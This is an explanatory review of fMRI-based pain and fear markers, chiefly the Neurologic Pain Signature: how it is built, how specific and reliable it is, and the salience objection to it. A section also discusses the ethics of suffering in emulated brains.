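# Specificity of Neural Pain and Fear Signatures as Evidence of Suffering

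## Pain, fear, suffering and what a brain scan measures

When people feel pain or fear inside a brain scanner, activity tends to change in the same parts of the brain from one person to the next. Researchers have used these regularities to build numerical markers. A computer calculates a score from an image of someone's brain, and the score should rise with the pain or fear the person feels. The best known marker for pain is the Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS), a fixed map of weights that dates from 2013. Doctors would like such a marker for people who cannot say what they feel, such as infants and patients with severe brain injuries. Some philosophers imagine eventually using one on computer copies of brains. All of these uses depend on the marker's specificity, which means, roughly, how reliably the score stays low when the person is not in pain or afraid. They also depend on exactly what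 the marker measures, and everyday language does not clearly separate several of the possibilities.

### Nociception, pain, unpleasantness and suffering

Nociception is the nervous system's detection and processing of harmful or potentially harmful stimuli, while pain is an experience. Nociception can occur without pain. For example, a footballer may gash a shin during a match and feel no pain until seeing the wound afterwards, even though nerve endings in the skin detected the injury when it happened and sent signals to the spinal cord. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), whose definition most researchers follow, describes pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience of the kind that goes with actual or potential damage to the body. UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* reports that the IASP revised its wording in 2020, and that the accompanying notes state that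 pain cannot be inferred from activity in sensory neurons alone.

Pain also occurs where doctors can find no injury. *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* gives the examples of fibromyalgia, chronic low-back pain and pain that persists after a wound has healed. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner, in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, think such cases expose a fault in the definition, which ties pain to tissue damage but also covers patients who truthfully report pain when a doctor correctly finds no damage. Whether or not the definition is faulty, these cases mean that a brain marker for pain can't be checked against the state of the patient's tissues.

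Pain itself has two parts. The sensory part is where it is, how strong it is, and whether it burns or stabs, while the unpleasantness is how much the person minds it. People in pain seldom separate the two, but the proportions vary a good deal. Someone who digs a thumb into a stiff shoulder may feel a strong ache and hardly mind it. Unpleasantness also occurs without pain. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* (Mouraux and Iannetti, 2018) gives the example of fingernails scraping a blackboard.

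Suffering is a felt state that is bad for the one who has it. Pain is one of its many sources, but a runner at the end of a marathon may be in considerable pain and still be delighted. A recent widower can suffer terribly without any physical pain. Someone who mistakes a coil of rope for a snake on a hike may freeze, heart pounding, before feeling afraid, and people often choose to watch films that frighten them. A marker could therefore track the body's defensive reaction without tracking felt fear, or track felt fear without tracking suffering.

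### What fMRI records

Most of the markers use images from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the brain's blood supply so that researchers can infer what the nerve cells are doing. Haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, slightly distorts a magnetic field once it has given up its oxygen, and this weakens the scanner's signal. When neurons become more active, nearby vessels widen and bring in much more fresh blood than the neurons need. *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance* (Koc, Rakowski and colleagues, 2026) puts the rise in blood flow at 30–50% and the rise in oxygen consumption at only 10–15%. The surplus flushes out the oxygen-poor haemoglobin, which raises the signal, known as the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. The change is typically less than 1%. It peaks four to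 six seconds after the neurons act and takes about 12 to 20 seconds to settle.

An fMRI image consists of voxels, cubes a few millimetres wide, each with a single signal value. A voxel can represent about a million brain cells, according to Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?*, and those cells may do different jobs. Recordings from single neurons in animals have found many cells that respond to harmful stimuli and, more weakly, to harmless touch, while others appear to respond only to stronger stimulation. A voxel can contain both kinds, and its single value doesn't separate them. Mouraux and Iannetti therefore caution that a failure to find pain-specific activity with fMRI would not show that the brain has none.

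To see which voxels respond to, say, a hot probe on the arm, researchers usually fit the same equation to each voxel separately:

Y = Xβ + ε

Y is the voxel's signal over the course of the scan. X contains the response expected from the timing of the stimuli, along with nuisance variables such as head movement. The weights β measure how much each of these contributes to the signal, and ε is the remaining noise. The voxel counts as active if the weight for the hot probe is reliably above zero. The result is always a comparison between two conditions, such as heat and warmth or heat and rest, so anything else that differs between them can affect it. For example, people often hold their breath when something hurts, which raises carbon dioxide in the blood. Carbon dioxide widens vessels throughout the brain, so the effect of a change in breathing can be mistaken for a response to the task.

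A signature runs in the opposite direction, from the values of many voxels to one prediction about the person.

The BOLD signal is a less uniform proxy for neural activity than researchers long assumed. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, scanned 40 healthy people who did mental arithmetic or recalled events from their own lives, and measured oxygen consumption alongside the BOLD signal. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen consumption changed in the opposite direction. On average, oxygen consumption rose in regions where the signal rose, but it did not consistently fall in regions where the signal fell. Neither task involved pain, so the 40% figure does not directly apply to pain studies. A marker can also predict pain ratings well even if the signal does not track oxygen consumption,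 as long as the link between signal and rating is stable. The finding casts more doubt on the common interpretation that a region with a weaker signal must be less active.

### Why every marker starts from people's reports

Researchers have to ask people in the scanner whether they are in pain to know which BOLD images show a brain in pain, because only the person being scanned can know. They most often ask for a rating from 0 to 10, a method that *Neuroimaging-based pain biomarkers* calls extensively validated. Mouraux and Iannetti conclude that comparison with verbal reports is the only way to test the sensitivity and specificity of any other measure of pain.

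Brain markers of pain are learned from people's ratings, which makes it hard to show that a scan is more objective than a report. Patients do misreport pain, exaggerating to get a busy nurse's attention or playing it down so as not to seem weak. But if a marker disagrees with a patient's rating, there is no third measure to show which is wrong. The best argument for the marker is statistical. Mouraux and Iannetti allow that ratings from many volunteers in a controlled experiment may be more trustworthy than one patient's rating in a clinic. A marker built on the volunteers' ratings might then, in principle, correct the patient's. This argument assumes that the patient's brain works like the volunteers' brains, and Mouraux and Iannetti warn that this may not be true of infants, people with disorders of consciousness and people under anaesthesia. These patients also cannot provide ratings to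 check the marker against.

Chronic pain poses another difficulty because it usually has no stimulus that an experimenter can switch on and off. As of 2016, according to *Legal and ethical issues of using brain imaging to diagnose pain*, no brain-imaging marker for it existed. More recently, *Biological markers and psychosocial factors predict chronic pain conditions* trained models on data from the brain, bones, blood or genes to separate people who reported pain from people who reported none. Such models are usually scored by the probability that they rank a randomly chosen person with pain above a randomly chosen person without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The biological models scored between 0.55 and 0.59 for chronic pain and between 0.52 and 0.54 for acute pain. Models that used factors such as mood, sleep and life stresses scored above 0.70. Identifying which people have pain is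 harder than telling a painful burn from a mild one in the same volunteer, so success at the easier task doesn't guarantee success at the harder one.

### The pain matrix

Painful stimuli usually raise activity in a set of brain regions that researchers named the pain matrix. The primary somatosensory cortex, a strip of the brain's surface that runs from the top of the head down towards each ear, maps touch across the body. The secondary somatosensory cortex lies below it, in the upper lip of the deep groove along the side of the brain. The insula is hidden inside that groove. The anterior cingulate cortex is on the inner face of each half of the brain and curves around the front of the fibres that join the halves. The thalamus, a pair of egg-shaped bodies near the centre of the brain, relays signals from the spinal cord to the other four regions.

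Mouraux and Iannetti cite a study in monkeys in which 40% of this relay's projections went to the rear of the insula, 30% to the secondary somatosensory cortex and 24% to the middle part of the cingulate. Fewer than 5% reached the primary somatosensory cortex. This wiring explains why the regions respond to harmful stimuli but doesn't show how much else they respond to, so calling them the "pain matrix" somewhat prejudges the question. Research on fear has focused on the amygdala, an almond-shaped cluster of cells deep in each temporal lobe.

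### Sensitivity and specificity

In a hypothetical group of 100 people in brain scanners, 20 are in pain and 80 are not. A marker flags 18 of the 20 people in pain, so its sensitivity, the share of cases with the state that it detects, is 90%. It also flags 12 of the other 80, so its specificity, the share of cases without the state that it correctly leaves unflagged, is 68 out of 80, or 85%. Of the 30 people flagged, 12 are not in pain. Inferring a mental state from a brain reading, which neuroscientists call reverse inference, therefore requires knowing how common the state is among the people scanned, as well as the marker's sensitivity and specificity.

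The 85% specificity also depends on what the 80 people without pain are experiencing. If they are lying quietly with nothing to attend to, a marker of mere alertness could do as well. If they were hearing fingernails scrape a blackboard, the specificity might fall sharply even though the marker was the same. Mouraux and Iannetti therefore ask for control stimuli that match pain in unpleasantness, relevance to behaviour and salience, the capacity to capture attention. They also prefer the word "selectivity", which comes in degrees, to "specificity". On their strict reading, activity specific to pain never occurs without pain, and nobody can test every painless condition. Specificity expressed as a percentage also comes in degrees, so the disagreement is largely about wording, provided one always asks what pain is being compared with.

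### Sandberg's emulated mouse

Marker research studies living brains, while a separate line of research raised the question of suffering in copied ones. A brain emulation is a computer simulation meant to reproduce the causal workings of a particular brain, neuron by neuron. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from looser simulation, which only has to match the brain's outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory, or report that it was gone, because it would produce its answers in the same way as the original brain. Building one requires recording a living brain's activity, slicing and imaging the brain after death to map its connections, and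 fitting a model to both sets of data. Zanichelli and colleagues judged in 2025 that this work had not gone beyond proofs of concept for mice and humans.

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg, an Oxford philosopher with a background in computational neuroscience, asked what researchers may ethically do to an emulated brain. He expected animals to be emulated first, since their brains are smaller and easier to obtain. Emulated animals are appealing partly because they might replace living ones in experiments. But the more faithful an emulation is, the more useful it is for experiments and the stronger the reason to think it retains whatever made those experiments cruel.

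The paper's most quoted line, which appears in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, is that if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, then anyone who does it to a software mouse acts on "the same cruel impulse". This point is about the person doing the pinching, and would hold even if the software felt nothing. On the mouse itself, Sandberg argues from uncertainty. People will probably never agree on whether software can suffer, and there is no easy way to prove it, so it is safer to assume that an emulated animal may have the same mental properties as the original and to treat it accordingly, unless evidence turns up against this. He suggested giving it virtual painkillers or leaving out the pain systems.

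In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg said that internal electrical activity unlike the real animal's would count as evidence against the software deserving concern. A more specific test would look for particular patterns of brain activity. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) considers such a test, imagining a company that runs an emulated human called Emma and might monitor her for states known to correspond to pain and suffering in humans. It also points out that the company's real incentive is to prevent the appearance of suffering, and that disabling Emma's pain centre would probably impair her in other ways.

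Some philosophers doubt that an emulated brain would have any experiences to monitor. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) reports an objection from Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness might depend on how living neurons convert information between electrical and chemical form. If so, an emulation that copies the brain at the level of whole neurons could leave out something consciousness requires. Sandberg hoped to eventually build a human emulation and ask it whether it is in pain, which would provide some evidence that we can't get by asking a mouse.

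### From a reading to a verdict

Suppose, then, that a marker returns a high pain score for a subject who cannot speak. To conclude that the subject is suffering, one has to accept all of the following:

1. The signal that the marker reads reflects what the neurons are doing.
2. The score goes up when people are in pain, going by their own reports.
3. The score stays low when they are not in pain, even if they are startled, disgusted or paying close attention.
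4. Pain was likely enough to begin with that a positive reading makes it the best explanation.
5. What held for the volunteers who gave the ratings also holds for this subject.
6. The subject feels the state, and it is bad for the subject.

The same chain of inference applies to fear, with one more step that can fail, from the defensive reaction to the feeling. For a hospital patient, the signal still comes from blood in a human brain, though perhaps a badly damaged one. An emulated mouse has no blood, but researchers could read the state of every simulated neuron directly, which no scanner can do. They would still be interpreting those states with a marker trained on data from people who could report their pain.

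## How the neurologic pain signature works

The Neurologic Pain Signature is a map that assigns a weight to each voxel in a brain image. To apply it, a researcher multiplies the activity in each voxel by its weight and adds up the products to get one pain score. Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, derived the map from 20 people and tested it on another 94. All 114 were healthy, and all the physical pain came from heat on the left forearm.

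### Building the map

In the first study, each trial began with a warning cue and eight seconds of waiting, followed by ten seconds of heat. After a rest, the volunteer had four seconds to recall the pain and rate it. The researchers adjusted the temperatures for each person so that everyone felt the same four levels: painless warmth (41.0°C on average) and three grades of pain (43.3, 45.4 and 47.1°C). Each level came up 12 times. Averaging the trials at each level produced four brain images per person, 80 in all, each paired with an average rating on a nine-point scale.

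Wager and colleagues wanted to predict the rating from the image. They first used NeuroSynth, a database that pools the results of published brain-imaging studies, to select only voxels in regions that pain studies tend to report. This removes a lot of noise, but the map also leaves out any pain-related activity outside those regions.

Even then, the voxels far outnumbered the 80 images. With more weights than images, countless sets of weights fit the ratings perfectly, and most of them would fail on a new person. The researchers dealt with this by using LASSO-PCR, which combines two standard techniques. Principal components analysis finds groups of voxels whose signals rise and fall together from image to image, and so replaces a huge number of voxel values with a few dozen component values. The LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) then fits the ratings to those components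 and penalises large coefficients. With ratings measured from their average, it minimises

Σⱼ (yⱼ − Σₖ γₖzⱼₖ)² + λ Σₖ |γₖ|

Here yⱼ is the rating that goes with image j, zⱼₖ is how strongly component k appears in that image, and γₖ is the component's coefficient. The first term measures how far the predictions are from the ratings. The second grows with the size of the coefficients, and a larger λ pushes more of them to exactly zero, which removes components that add little to the prediction. Each remaining component is a weighted sum of voxels, so the researchers can convert the coefficients back into one weight per voxel.

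To test the method on people it had not been fitted to, the researchers fitted the weights to 19 of the 20 volunteers, predicted the ratings of the one left out, and repeated this for each volunteer. The predictions were off by about one point on the nine-point scale, and their correlation with the real ratings was 0.74.

All 80 training images showed a brain during warmth or painful heat. The algorithm never received images of brains responding to a loud noise or an upsetting photograph, so training did not penalise weights that would also give those responses a high score. Any specificity to pain would be a by-product of learning to tell stronger heat from weaker, and researchers could check for it only by testing the finished map on people in other states.

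### From an image to a score

The score is what mathematicians call a dot product:

S = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of voxel i and xᵢ is the activity there. Take a toy brain of three voxels with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3. An image with activity of 2, 1 and −1 scores 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.5. An image with activity of 1, 2 and 1 scores only 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.6, although its total activity is twice as high. The score depends on where the activity is, down to differences between neighbouring voxels in the same region.

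The largest positive weights are in regions of the pain matrix, such as the thalamus and the insula. The negative weights are in regions such as the posterior cingulate cortex, near the back of the brain's inner surface. Han, Ashar and colleagues (2022), in *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based neurologic pain signature*, link the negative regions to emotion, social thought and thinking about oneself, and note that they get no direct input from the body's damage detectors. When activity in these regions drops below its resting level, multiplying that negative change by a negative weight raises the score, so part of a high score could in principle come from a person no longer daydreaming.

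A dot product also grows with the overall strength of the image, so doubling every voxel's signal doubles the score. Some researchers therefore use cosine similarity, which removes the effect of overall strength and measures only how closely the image's spatial pattern matches the signature's. Han and colleagues found no significant difference between the two measures in how well they tracked pain or how stable they were.

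### Cutoffs and paired comparisons

Wager and colleagues used the score to classify images in two ways. In the first, they counted any image that scored above a cutoff as pain. In the second, which they call a forced-choice test, they compared two images from the same person and labelled the higher-scoring one as more painful.

The forced-choice test did better almost everywhere because it compares two images from the same person. Suppose a person's score is roughly S = a + gP, where P is the pain, a is that person's baseline and g is how strongly their BOLD signal responds. Both a and g vary from person to person for reasons unrelated to pain, such as the state of their blood vessels, so comparing S with a fixed cutoff mixes these differences up with differences in pain. Subtracting one image's score from the other's gives g(P₁ − P₂), which removes the baseline. As long as g is positive,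 the sign depends only on which image involved more pain. For example, someone who scores 1.2 in pain and 0.3 in warmth falls below a cutoff of 1.40 both times, but the forced-choice test still correctly identifies the pain image.

The forced-choice test always picks one image as more painful, even if neither shows pain. In the second study, it separated strong but painless warmth from mild warmth with 100% accuracy. A perfect result therefore shows that the score ranks a person's sensations correctly, but not that any of them hurt. When a patient can't speak, clinicians often need to know whether there is any pain at all. Wager and colleagues thought that the cutoff would be useful in a wider range of clinical situations, though they acknowledged that it predicts less well.

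A cutoff from one scanner also can't simply be reused on another. The best cutoff for telling pain from warmth in the first study was 1.40, on a scanner with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla. The second study used a 3-tesla scanner from a different manufacturer. Field strength affects the size of the BOLD signal, and the score is a weighted sum of that signal, so the researchers estimated the cutoff again and got 1.32. That change was small, but scores from other laboratories can be on a completely different scale. *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature against breathlessness*, which found that the score also rises when people struggle for breath or tap their fingers against their thumb, reports average scores of roughly 13 to 70, far too high for a cutoff of 1.40 to be useful.

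### The four studies

The table below shows the main results of the 2013 paper. The last column is the share of people for whom the forced-choice test gave the right answer.

| Comparison | People | Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: painful heat and warmth | 20 | 1.40 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Study 1: painful heat and waiting for it | 20 | 0.36 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
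| Study 1: painful heat and recalling it | 20 | 0.54 | 95% | 94% | 100% |
| Study 2: painful and painless heat | 33 | 1.32 | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Study 3: painful heat and warmth | 40 | 1.40 | 85% | 78% | 93% |
| Study 3: painful heat and photo of ex-partner | 40 | 1.40 | 85% | 73% | 95% |
| Study 4: painful heat and warmth, before the drug | 21 | 1.40 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

In studies 1 and 2, the researchers chose the cutoff that made the fewest errors on the same data they were classifying, which somewhat inflates the measured accuracy. Studies 3 and 4 were a harder test because they used study 1's cutoff of 1.40 unchanged. For painful heat against warmth, specificity fell from 95% to 78% and 81%. Some of that drop probably comes from noise, since study 3 averaged 8 trials per condition and study 4 only 3, compared with 12 in study 1. But studies 3 and 4 are closer to clinical use, where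 a doctor would apply a published cutoff to a new patient.

Study 2 had 33 new volunteers, who felt 75 bursts of heat at six temperatures between 44.3 and 49.3°C. After each burst, they said whether it had hurt and then rated how warm or painful it was. The researchers applied the weights from study 1 unchanged. Scores rose with every step in temperature and correlated at 0.73 with reported pain. Telling clear pain from heat near the pain threshold was harder, with 88% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and needed a much higher cutoff of 2.50.

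Study 3 tested whether the score would also go up for emotional pain. Its 40 volunteers had recently been through a romantic break-up and still felt intensely rejected. In the scanner, they felt painful heat or mild warmth, or looked at a photograph of their ex-partner or a close friend. They felt worse seeing the ex-partner than the friend, and the difference was about as large as that between painful heat and warmth. Seeing the ex-partner rather than the friend also raised activity in the anterior insula, the secondary somatosensory cortex and other regions of the pain matrix, so anyone judging by these regions alone could have mistaken rejection for physical pain.

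The signature did better, but with a specificity of 73%, about 11 of the 40 people still scored above the cutoff when they saw the photograph of their ex. About 9 did so with warmth and about 5 with the friend's photograph. Warmth caused almost as many false alarms as rejection, which suggests that many of them came from high baselines or noise and had little to do with rejection. The forced-choice results fit this reading. Within one person, the score was higher for heat than for the ex 95% of the time, but higher for the ex than for the friend only 56% of the time, which is close to chance.

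Wager and colleagues then calculated scores from single regions, such as the anterior cingulate, that had responded to both heat and rejection. Within each region, the pattern of weights still distinguished pain from rejection, with an average accuracy of 78%. This is the paper's best evidence that the pattern within a region matters, because a map that only detected skin stimulation in one region and pictures in another could not have separated the two conditions within a single region. But heat and photographs differ in many other ways, including how strongly they grab attention.

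In study 4, 21 volunteers received remifentanil, a powerful opioid painkiller, while the researchers alternated painful heat with warmth. Each volunteer received the drug twice, once knowingly and once after being told that they were getting no drug. Scores fell as the drug's estimated concentration in the brain rose, and were 53% lower at its peak. People's beliefs about the drug did not affect the size of the drop.

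### What the score adds to the temperature

A measure of heat alone, such as a thermometer on the forearm, would also be higher in painful trials than in warm ones. But remifentanil halved the score while the heat stayed the same, so the score doesn't measure only heat. Opioids act on the spinal cord as well as the brain, though, and can weaken the signal before it reaches the brain. A marker of nociception would also fall, so this result doesn't establish whether the score follows felt pain.

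In Study 2, Wager and colleagues tested this more directly. The same temperature hurt more on some trials than on others, so they could check whether the score still predicted the ratings after adjusting for temperature. In painful trials it did, though the coefficient linking score and rating fell from 0.20 to 0.13, so about two-thirds of the link remained. In painless trials, the score was only weakly linked to how warm the heat felt (0.06), and after the adjustment the link was no longer distinguishable from chance. They concluded that the score mainly reflects the sensation of pain but also, to some degree, the strength of the stimulus.

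In its summary of the early studies, *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* describes the score as following felt pain more closely than the stimulus, in both intensity and timing. Later data suggest a smaller gap. When Han and colleagues analysed eight more heat studies, the score tracked temperature about as consistently as it tracked pain ratings. Some things that change how much pain people report, including placebos, hardly change the score.

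None of this separates how strong a pain is from how unpleasant it is. *Distinct Brain Systems* notes that the two usually correlate above 0.9 in such experiments and that the original studies did not try to distinguish them.

### How stable the score is

Han and colleagues analysed eight heat studies with 295 participants and nearly 16,000 single-trial images, none of which had been used to build the map. Within individuals, the link between score and pain rating had an effect size of 1.45, which is conventionally considered very large. This effect size compares the average correlation with how much the correlation varies between people, so it is large because almost everyone showed a positive link. The correlations themselves were modest, averaging between 0.14 and 0.35 depending on the study, so a score from a single burst of heat is a rather weak indicator of how much that burst hurt.

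Averaging trials helps a great deal because it divides random noise by the square root of the number of trials. Averaging 25 trials cuts the noise to a fifth. *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception* combined the score with a second signature, designed to capture influences on pain other than the incoming signal. Together they explained 25.7% of the variation in ratings of single trials, but 89.4% of the variation in averages of 25 trials with similar ratings. Most of the near-perfect accuracies in this field are for averages like these.

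Comparing one person with another is much harder. Across the eight studies, people with higher average scores reported only slightly more pain, with a correlation of about 0.20, and only the smallest study, with 17 people, found a significant link on its own. Han and colleagues explain the weak link partly by how people report pain, since some are stoical and others complain readily, and partly by the score, which is affected by differences in breathing, heart rate, head movement and the size of the BOLD response. They conclude that differences in the signature can't be used as a proxy for differences in reported pain between people. This is a bigger problem for the cutoff than for the forced-choice test, because a cutoff compares a patient with everyone else.

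The differences between people that the signature would have to capture are large. In *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave 399 people laser pulses of identical energy, and the participants' average pain ratings ranged from 0.8 to 9.9 on a scale of 0 to 10. Brain responses correlated with these differences, but for half of the voxels with a correlation, detecting it reliably took a sample of at least 280 people. A model trained specifically on differences between people predicted their sensitivity with correlations of 0.20 to 0.56, depending on the dataset. The scans therefore hold some information about who feels more pain, but even the highest of these correlations leaves more than two-thirds of the variation unexplained.

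A marker should also give the same person a similar score when tested again. The usual measure of this is the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 if differences between people are stable across tests and near 0 if they are mostly noise. Within a single day, the signature reached 0.84, which is considered excellent, while pain ratings reached 0.92. Over about five days, the signature's figure was 0.74. Over a month, in 40 people with chronic back pain, it was 0.46, although that study gave each person only five trials per session. Pain ratings reached excellent reliability with one trial, but Han and colleagues estimate that the signature needs at least 60, which at ten seconds each would mean ten minutes of painful heat.

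Reliability also depended on the comparison condition. It averaged 0.81 when the researchers measured the response to hot stimuli against a resting baseline, but fell to 0.25 when they subtracted the response to the mildest heat. Subtracting one noisy measurement from another adds noise, which may fully explain the drop. Han and colleagues also raise the possibility that part of the stable response is to being touched by something warm, whether or not it hurts.

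### Pain from other parts of the body

The signature was trained on painful heat applied to the forearm, but it also responds to pain elsewhere in the body. In *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation*, Van Oudenhove, Kragel and colleagues (2020) tested it on 165 people from seven studies. Researchers in those studies had inflated balloons in the gullet, stomach or rectum, pressed on the vulva or heated the skin. In 98% of participants, the score was higher during the painful or uncomfortable stimulation than during the comparison condition. The response was about as strong for the gullet as for heated skin but less than half as strong for the stomach and rectum, which suggests that pain deep in the gut also involves activity that the signature misses. Some of the studies compared pain only with rest, which is an easy test to pass.

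The same researchers then took 15 people from each of 18 other studies. Six of the studies involved pain, and the other 12 involved demanding mental tasks or negative emotions. With one cutoff for everyone, specificity was 92% and sensitivity 73%. These figures are probably a fairer measure of how the signature performs in varied conditions than the 93% for both in the 2013 paper's second study. Specificity was higher than sensitivity partly because the sample had twice as many people out of pain as in it. With that ratio, the cutoff that gives the fewest errors overall will be high, and it will miss more of the people in pain.

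Han and colleagues cite a study of a person who could not feel pain because of a mutation in a sodium channel gene. Capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, normally makes skin more sensitive to pain and raises the signature's score, but it did not raise this person's score.

The signature remains weakest for chronic pain. Wager and colleagues warned in 2013 that nobody had validated it for clinical pain and that a low score could not rule out pain in someone whose brain processes it unusually. Choong-Wan Woo, who worked on the original signature, has since helped develop personalised models as an alternative to a single fixed map. According to AlphaGalileo's *Discovering the “Brain Fingerprints” of Chronic Pain*, his team repeatedly scanned patients with fibromyalgia over more than half a year and built models that could track changes in each patient's spontaneous pain. Each model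 has to learn from the patient's own continuous reports, so this approach can't help patients who are unable to report their pain.

### Adding the spinal cord

Signals from an injury pass through the spinal cord, which can amplify or dampen them before they reach the brain. Two recent signatures include the cord, but most pain markers leave it out because it is hard to scan. It is thin, it moves with each heartbeat and breath, and the surrounding bone distorts the scanner's magnetic field.

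*A corticospinal signature for interindividual pain sensitivity* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, December 2025) describes a model that uses a resting scan of a person's brain and spinal cord to predict how easily heat hurts them. The model relies on 29 connections, which are pairs of regions whose activity tends to rise and fall together. In 36 new people, its predictions correlated at 0.45 with their actual pain thresholds. It also predicted pain severity in 22 patients with diabetes and 24 with shingles. The model estimates a lasting trait, so a high reading would mean that someone is prone to pain but wouldn't show that they are in pain now.

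Lin and colleagues credit the spinal cord for much of the model's success. Across their two validation datasets, the full model explained 22% of the variation in thresholds, compared with 3% for a model trained only on the brain. But when they deleted connections from the finished model, removing those that involved the cord harmed its performance less than removing connections at random. The cord data may have helped mainly by letting them remove the cord's influence from the links between brain regions. The model distinguished painful heat from a cool 25°C sensation 74% of the time, but this is about as easy a test of specificity as they could have chosen.

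A second model, from June 2026, does aim at pain in the moment. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Corticospinal Model Offers New Way to Predict Pain* (2026) describes how researchers at its Institute of Psychology trained the Corticospinal Pain Intensity Pattern on painful heat. The model predicted pain ratings better than models of the brain or spinal cord alone, and it also worked for electric shocks. It did not predict how intense an itch was, or how much empathy people felt when they watched someone else in pain. Itch is a much better comparison than coolness because, like the heat pain, it is unpleasant and starts in the skin. But this result doesn't show that the model's score stays low during an itch. The score could rise to the same high level for every itch, faint or strong, which would falsely indicate pain without predicting the itch's intensity.

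## The salience objection to brain markers of pain

Anything that hurts also tends to grab attention. A brain region that responds to painful heat may therefore be responding to the heat's salience rather than the pain, and a marker built on that region could give a high score to someone who had just heard a door slam. The 2013 tests of the NPS don't rule this out, because they compared painful heat with mild warmth, which is much less salient, and with photographs of ex-partners, which may be upsetting but don't touch the skin.

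### A detector of important events

*The Pain Matrix Reloaded* (Legrain, Iannetti and colleagues, 2011) gives the fullest statement of this objection. Researchers had treated the pain matrix as a signature of pain mainly because its activity rises with the intensity of the pain and often changes when something, such as distraction, changes how much people hurt. Legrain and colleagues accept both observations but think salience can explain them. A hotter probe hurts more, but it also stands out more from everything else the person is sensing. Experiments that only make a painful stimulus stronger or weaker therefore can't show whether the activity reflects pain or salience.

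Salience in this sense depends on how a stimulus contrasts with its surroundings and with what has just happened, so the same stimulus can be more or less salient at different times. For example, continuously brushing the skin makes painful stimuli harder to detect and weakens the brain's response to them, though the stimuli are unchanged.

Legrain and colleagues propose that the pain matrix detects events that may matter to the body's safety, turns attention towards them and prepares a reaction. Such events can come through any of the senses and need not hurt. In one experiment they describe, harmless electric pulses disrupted people's performance on a listening task only when people believed the pulses might be very painful.

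The proposal is that most of the activity that fMRI and scalp electrodes record in the pain matrix is related to salience. This is compatible with some brain activity being specific to pain, and with the pain matrix contributing to pain. It is still a serious problem for a marker, because a marker is based only on the recorded activity.

### Laser, touch, light and sound

Mouraux, Diukova and colleagues (2011), in *A multisensory investigation of the functional significance of the “pain matrix”*, tested the idea by comparing four senses in the same people. While in a scanner, 14 volunteers received 32 each of four brief stimuli in an unpredictable order: a painful laser pulse on the top of the right foot, a harmless electric pulse at the ankle, a bright white disk on a screen above the foot, and a loud tone. At intervals, they rated how strongly each kind of stimulus captured their attention.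 The laser averaged 6.1 and the others between 5.0 and 5.2, but the differences were not statistically significant.

All four kinds of stimulus raised activity in the thalamus, the insula, the anterior cingulate and the secondary somatosensory cortex. The part of the primary somatosensory cortex that maps the foot responded only to the laser and the electric pulse, so its activity distinguished touch from sight and sound but not pain from harmless touch. Only a few small patches responded to the laser alone, mostly at the edges of larger areas that responded to all four.

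A voxel that responds to all four stimuli may still respond more to one of them. In the insula, the anterior cingulate and the secondary somatosensory cortex, the laser produced a larger response than the harmless stimuli. Mouraux and colleagues attributed this difference to salience. Across all four senses, salience ratings accounted for 38% to 50% of the variation in these regions' responses, and when volunteers found the laser less salient than the harmless stimuli, it produced a smaller response. This is good evidence that salience strongly affects these responses, but at least half the variation remained unexplained, and 14 people are too few to rule out a modest extra response to pain.

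The volunteers might also have been expecting the laser whenever they heard a tone or saw the disk. To check this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 14 men who received no painful stimuli. The men heard a sound every 1.8 seconds. Most were the same tone, but 15% were a higher tone that signaled them to press a button, and another 15% were odd sounds, such as a whistle, that they were to ignore. Both kinds of rare sound produced larger responses than the standard tone in much of the same network, including the thalamus and the middle of the cingulate, so expecting pain can't be the whole explanation.

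The insula, however, responded significantly more only to the rare tones that required a button press, and not to odd noises that people could ignore. Legrain and colleagues distinguish salience, which depends on the stimulus and how it contrasts with others, from relevance, which depends on what the person is trying to do. The insula result fits relevance better than salience alone, so the "salience" account may cover two explanations, neither of which requires pain.

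### Repeated and unexpected stimuli

If the pain matrix's response reflects salience, researchers should be able to change the response without changing the pain. Most studies that have tried this used electrodes on the scalp to measure the brain's electrical response in the first second or so after a stimulus.

Legrain and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which Iannetti and others gave volunteers three identical laser pulses, one second apart, at four different strengths. The brain's response to the first pulse closely followed how much it hurt. The second and third pulses hurt just as much, but the responses to them were much smaller, seemingly because the volunteers could tell when the next pulse was coming. In experiments where the gap between pulses varied unpredictably, the response to the repeated pulse did not shrink, even when the gap was only a quarter of a second, which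 suggests that the smaller responses were not simply due to neurons needing time to recover.

Brain responses can also grow when the stimulus is no more intense. In another experiment, volunteers responded to a visual signal while ignoring a laser that repeatedly struck the same part of the left hand. In 17% of trials, the laser struck a different part of the hand at the same intensity. These unexpected pulses produced larger brain responses, and the volunteers reacted more slowly to the visual signal that followed, as one would expect if the laser had drawn their attention away.

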